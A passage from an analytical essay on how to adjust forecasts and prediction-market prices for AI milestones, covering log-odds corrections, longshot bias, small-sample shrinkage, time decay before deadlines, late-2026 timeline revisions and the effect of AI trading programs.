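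0.40 × 1.04 = 41.6 cents

So the trader buys NO only if the true chance of YES is below 58.4%, and buying YES at 60 cents is worthwhile only if it is above 62.4%. Between those figures nobody has a reason to trade, and the price can be slightly wrong in either direction, so tied-up money gives almost no reason to lower a 60% forecast. At a price of 3%, the effect is one-sided. The price can stay too high because even a trader certain of NO would earn only 3 cents on 97.

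Extrapolation may also work better for scores than for launches. Forecasters can see the latest score and how quickly scores have risen, while a launch depends on a decision inside a company. This is a reason to expect bigger misses on launches, but not to expect them in a particular direction. There is little evidence for this explanation. The AI Digest survey's forecasts were almost exact on two of its five tests but 20 points too low on Cybench.

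### Moving 60% on the log-odds scale

Subtracting a fixed number of points from every forecast gives silly answers near the ends of the scale, since taking five points off 3% leaves less than nothing. Analysts therefore usually add or subtract on the log-odds scale. For 60%, with natural logarithms:

log-odds = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.405

A modest downward shift of 0.20 gives:

0.405 − 0.20 = 0.205

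corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.205)) ≈ 55%

The same shift lowers 90% to 88%, 60% to about 55%, and 3% to 2.5%. The five-point drop at 60% is close to the tilt toward YES in Kalshi's markets about a single person or company.

Longshot bias pulls the other way at 60%. Le's slope of 1.32 for Kalshi prices more than a month ahead gives:

1.32 × 0.405 ≈ 0.535, or about 63%

Applying the slope and then the shift gives about 58%. This is only a rough guide, because nobody estimated the two together. But applying only the downward correction leaves out a pattern that several large studies found.

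These corrections come from many markets. A correction from a small sample of AI questions is much less reliable. If their forecasts were mostly between 30% and 70%, the standard error of the shift is roughly:

1 ÷ √(n × 0.21)

With twenty independent questions, the standard error is 0.49. Two standard errors either side of a shift of −0.20 would put the corrected forecast anywhere from 32% to 77%.

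It makes sense to apply only part of such an estimate. The part to keep depends on how large real leans tend to be. Suppose they are typically about 0.20 in either direction, which is a guess. With s as the standard error:

share to keep = 0.20² ÷ (0.20² + s²)

An estimate based on another kind of question needs a further discount. For this, the table uses a correlation of 0.25 between the leans on the two kinds of question, which is also a guess.

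| Source of the estimated −0.20 shift | Share kept | Shift applied | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lean known exactly | 100% | −0.20 | 55% |
| 257 questions of the same kind | 68% | −0.14 | 57% |
| 20 questions of the same kind | 14% | −0.03 | 59% |
| 257 questions of another kind | 17% | −0.03 | 59% |

A larger discount could be reasonable for another kind of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to come late, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Forecasters can therefore be too optimistic about scores without being too optimistic about anything else.

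The rough comparison from the July 2021 study gave an AI-specific error of +0.05, with a standard error of 0.07. By the same method, a reader would keep about 30% of that error and lower a 60% forecast to about 58%. The questions behind this estimate are more than five years old. Even someone who trusted the correction would struggle to profit from it, because the gap between the best offers to buy and sell can easily be more than two points.

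### Correcting by question type and time to deadline

A single correction for all AI questions can make some forecasts worse. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power. Lowering all their forecasts would have made the ones about computing power more accurate but the ones about benchmarks less accurate.

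The right correction also depends on how much time is left before the deadline. In Expertium's data, early Manifold prices were much less accurate than late ones, so a correction estimated from early prices would be far too large for a market with three days left.

A price on an any-day question should also fall as time passes without the event. If Tern 4 is equally likely to appear on any remaining day and has a 60% chance today, then halfway to the deadline, without a launch, its chance should be:

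1 − 0.40^(1 ÷ 2) ≈ 37%

A price still at 60% in mid-March would mean either that traders had learned something encouraging or that they had stopped paying attention. If they had stopped paying attention, lowering the price would be reasonable regardless of the platform's average error.

Detailed corrections are less reliable because each one rests on fewer questions. Suppose an analyst has the equivalent of 420 independent AI questions. A shift estimated from all of them has a standard error of 0.11, or less than three percentage points for a forecast of 60%. If the analyst divides them evenly by three question types and four lengths of time to the deadline, each of the twelve groups has 35 questions and a standard error of 0.37, or about nine points. A sensible compromise is to move each group's estimate most of the way towards the average for all the questions, but less far for groups with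 more evidence.

Some past errors also had temporary causes. Prieto thought the biggest misses on computing probably came from jumps in graphics chip prices, caused by post-pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. A forecaster who adjusted a current forecast for those misses would in effect be predicting another chip shortage.

### Traders may have learned already

If everyone can see that market prices on AI questions are too high, traders can make money by selling YES shares until the error disappears. A reader who then lowers the forecast is correcting for the same error twice.

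Prieto said in discussing the tournament that he was about 80% confident Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks. He did not assume it would continue to, because forecasters might have become more bullish. He expected that they already had to some extent, and said that he certainly had.

Later surveys support him. In 2022, superforecasters thought olympiad gold by 2025 less likely than experts did. By June 2026, the two groups had switched positions on a different milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. Because the milestones differ, the comparison doesn't measure how much anyone's opinion changed, but it would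 be odd to assume that superforecasters still err as they did in 2022.

Learning can also go too far, because a miss doesn't always have an obvious lesson. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year. On those arguments, AI might by then have been completing eight-hour software tasks half the time. It was not. But the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical figure of about 210. Over a year, those rates give:

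2^(365 ÷ 135) ≈ 6.5 times

2^(365 ÷ 210) ≈ 3.3 times

Someone who saw the miss and went back to the historical rate would have expected about half the growth that the 2025 rate implied.

Extrapolating the crowd's own revisions is no safer. Metaculus's date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 between 2021 and 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. The date was still in 2033 (February) in June 2026, and only then moved to November 2030, though in 2023 it might have seemed obvious that it would keep getting earlier.

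There is good reason to doubt that traders have removed the error on real-money markets. The tilt toward YES in Kalshi's single-name markets seems to have kept growing into early 2026, and fear of trading against insiders may stop sellers from correcting it. Making no adjustment at all is therefore easier to defend for a forecast on Metaculus, where nobody risks money against an insider, than for a launch market on Kalshi.

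### The case for expecting faster progress

In late 2026, several prominent forecasters decided that they had expected too little of AI. On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

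Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was already speeding up research.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed, which gives a speed-up due to AI of:

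1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Even under the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Either the models were badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR estimated a pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, and at 1.1 there would be little speed-up to explain. The public version of the report also leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Still, METR's central estimate is large, and several simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues pointed to dates between 2027 and mid-2028.

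The same group has erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Their revisions have been uneven too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, twelve weeks before the November revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident".

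These forecasts can't be scored yet because none of the deadlines has passed. They are a reason to think that forecasts for 2027 may err in the opposite direction from forecasts on questions from 2023 to 2025.

Suppose the 60% for Tern 4 assumed the old pace, with the same chance of a launch every day. If everything at Northmoor then happened 1.7 times as fast, the chance would become:

1 − 0.40^1.7 ≈ 79%

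That correction is far too large for most current prices, because traders have read the same news. If they had already allowed for most of the speed-up and only a tenth more remained, the corrected forecast would be about 64%. Even that figure assumes that faster research brings faster launches, but a company can finish a model early and delay its release. The case for raising a forecast is stronger for test scores than for release dates, and stronger for a price from October 2026 than for one from December.

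### Trading by AI programs

AI programs now trade on these markets too, and some apparently make large profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a start-up founder whose program reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such stories don't show how well the typical program does, because founders whose programs lost everything are less likely to talk about it.

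If the programs shared a bias, they could push prices in one direction. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. All six predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by nearly three years. GPT-5.4 was right on 49.1% of questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, while always answering no would have been right on 57%.

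Taken at face value, this suggests that programs would sell YES on AI milestones too readily, pushing the price too low. A reader who then set a forecast below that price would add to the error.

But the way Wu and colleagues chose the dates probably explains much of the lateness. The date questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. For advances after that, its guess could be at most about seven months too early, but it could be years too late. For example, it guessed November 2029 for a finding on opioid receptors that came out in December 2025. This is the surprisingly-early bias again, and it would make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look late.

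The study also covers science in general rather than AI launches, and newer models may do better. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes others' summaries of a survey of superforecasters, but reports that the median respondent expected AI to beat top human forecasters on one standard test by 2028. A program that always predicted dates that were too late would also lose money to anyone who noticed the pattern and bet against it.

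Programs seem more likely to reduce the error by monitoring small markets that people neglect. Updating a price after a deadline has passed, or lowering a launch forecast slightly each day there is no news, requires no judgment about AI. If programs do more of this, corrections estimated from the thin markets of 2023 to 2025 will be too large for current markets.
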